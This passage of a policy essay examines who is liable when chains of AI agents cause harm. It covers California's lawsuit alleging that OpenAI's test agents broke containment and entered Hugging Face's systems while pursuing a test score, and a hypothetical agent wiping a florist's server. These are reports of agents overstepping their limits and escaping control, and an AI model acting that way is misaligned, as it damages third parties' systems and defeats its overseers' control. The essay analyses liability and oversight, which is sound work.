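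The complaint rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." DeBardeleben, who was not suing OpenAI, reached a similar view in August. In that account, the agents kept pursuing the objective OpenAI had given them after the containment failed, so the useful question is how agents seeking a good test score came to have real power over other people's systems.

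OpenAI has so far replied through the press. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other laboratories is not a legal defence, and it may not make a strong one, because American courts generally treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. Common practice may also be poor. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them.

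A week after the case was filed, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported no further step in court. The allegations are therefore untested, and no judge has ruled on whether running poorly monitored agents can be a public nuisance.

A smaller suit, which the public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed against OpenAI on 29 September, raises the issue of responsibility for agents more directly. Lotz describes two claims about the break-in. The first is that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and the second is that employees or officers caused this, either with actual knowledge or by deliberately avoiding finding out. To rule on the first claim, a court would have to decide whether a program can know something and whether its knowledge counts as the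 company's. The second concerns only what people knew, which courts are much more used to examining. But longer chains make the second claim harder to prove, since few people at the shop, for example, would know that the testing agent existed.

### How the answers differ

| | Force in December 2026 | What it would mean for the shop | Other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law, with later start dates for high-risk duties | No duty under Articles 14 or 26, because a code review isn't high-risk | Separate duties for providers and deployers |
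| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Name who is responsible and require approval before destructive acts | Agree on responsibilities in advance |
| AB 316 | Binding law | It can't blame the agent's autonomy | The same rule for makers, modifiers and users |
| California's suit | Allegations | Little direct effect, since one wiped server hardly endangers the public | None, because OpenAI filled every role |

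A regulator can enforce the EU's duties even if nobody has been harmed, whereas AB 316 matters only once somebody has been harmed and has sued. Of the four, AB 316 is the only one that would clearly help the florist today, and it would do so only by preventing the defendant from raising one defense.

The suit against OpenAI may well become the leading case on agents that escape control, but it will do little to clarify liability in a chain that crosses companies. OpenAI made the models, set the task, built the test environment and ran the agents. If the state wins, the florist will know that a company in all those roles can be responsible, but not how to divide the blame among three companies that each had one of them.

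### The case for holding the deployer responsible for the whole tree

The simplest rule would make the shop answer for every agent below its orchestrator, wherever those agents ran, because the shop decided to delegate and gains from the work. DeBardeleben points out that organisations choose whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it, what evidence to keep and which risks to accept. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, notes that delegation within organisations redistributes responsibility without removing it, and that the delegate stays subject to supervision.

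This rule also keeps a company from reducing its liability by adding layers of delegation, which would make its agents harder to oversee. If each handover passed half of the responsibility to the next party, the shop would bear 50% of a loss after one handover and 12.5% after three.

Full responsibility gives the shop a reason to prevent harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the review will destroy $1 million worth of other people's data, an expected loss of $10,000. Testing on a sealed copy of the server would cost $4,000 and remove the danger. A shop that has to pay for the whole loss will pay for the test, but a shop that expects to pay only a third would save about $3,300 on average by testing, which is less than the test costs, so it has a financial reason to take the risk.

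DeBardeleben accepts most of this argument but adds that liability affects an agent only through what the company does beforehand. Unless it leads to controls and usable records, it arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact". DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action never be its only approver and auditor. A shop that was liable for the whole tree of agents would have good reason to follow that advice, though a small shop may not know how.

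### The case for sharing responsibility

Now suppose the testing firm could remove the same danger for $500 by changing a setting. If the shop bears the whole loss, the firm has no reason to spend the money unless the shop requires it by contract, and the shop may not know the setting exists. Liability works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and in a chain that crosses companies, that will often not be the deployer.

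Model makers also decide some things that no deployer controls, such as how they train a model to delegate. When a maker fixes a problem, it protects every customer, who would otherwise each have to find the problem alone.

The shop's control may be weak under Mateescu's conditions for legitimate delegation. Users must be able to decide what they delegate, and Mateescu does not accept broad consent to a platform's terms as such a decision. Oversight also fails when a delegation chain becomes too complex to follow. If the reviewer engaged the testing firm because a default setting allowed it, nobody at the shop chose to rely on that firm. This is a good argument for making the maker of the default share the loss, but a weaker one for excusing the shop, which could have restricted the reviewer's tools.

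Equal shares would bring back the problem of the $4,000 copy, because each company would get only a third of the benefit of its own precautions. Dividing the loss by fault largely avoids this, because a company that neglects a cheap precaution would pay most of the loss and so has reason to take it. For the florist, the best combination is probably a full claim against the shop and against anyone else at fault, with the companies settling the shares among themselves. California's rules on economic loss already come close to that.

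But dividing liability by fault depends on evidence, and the company that holds the logs may have the most to lose from disclosing them. Lack of evidence is already an issue in the suit against OpenAI, where the state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In the florist's case, the shop might have a complete record of its own agents but nothing from the testing firm except a message that the job was done.

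A new EU directive on product liability offers one remedy. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The florist could not use the directive, because it covers only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. But the same presumption would suit chains of agents. Under that rule, a testing firm that could not or would not show what its agent did would have to prove that the agent was not at fault.
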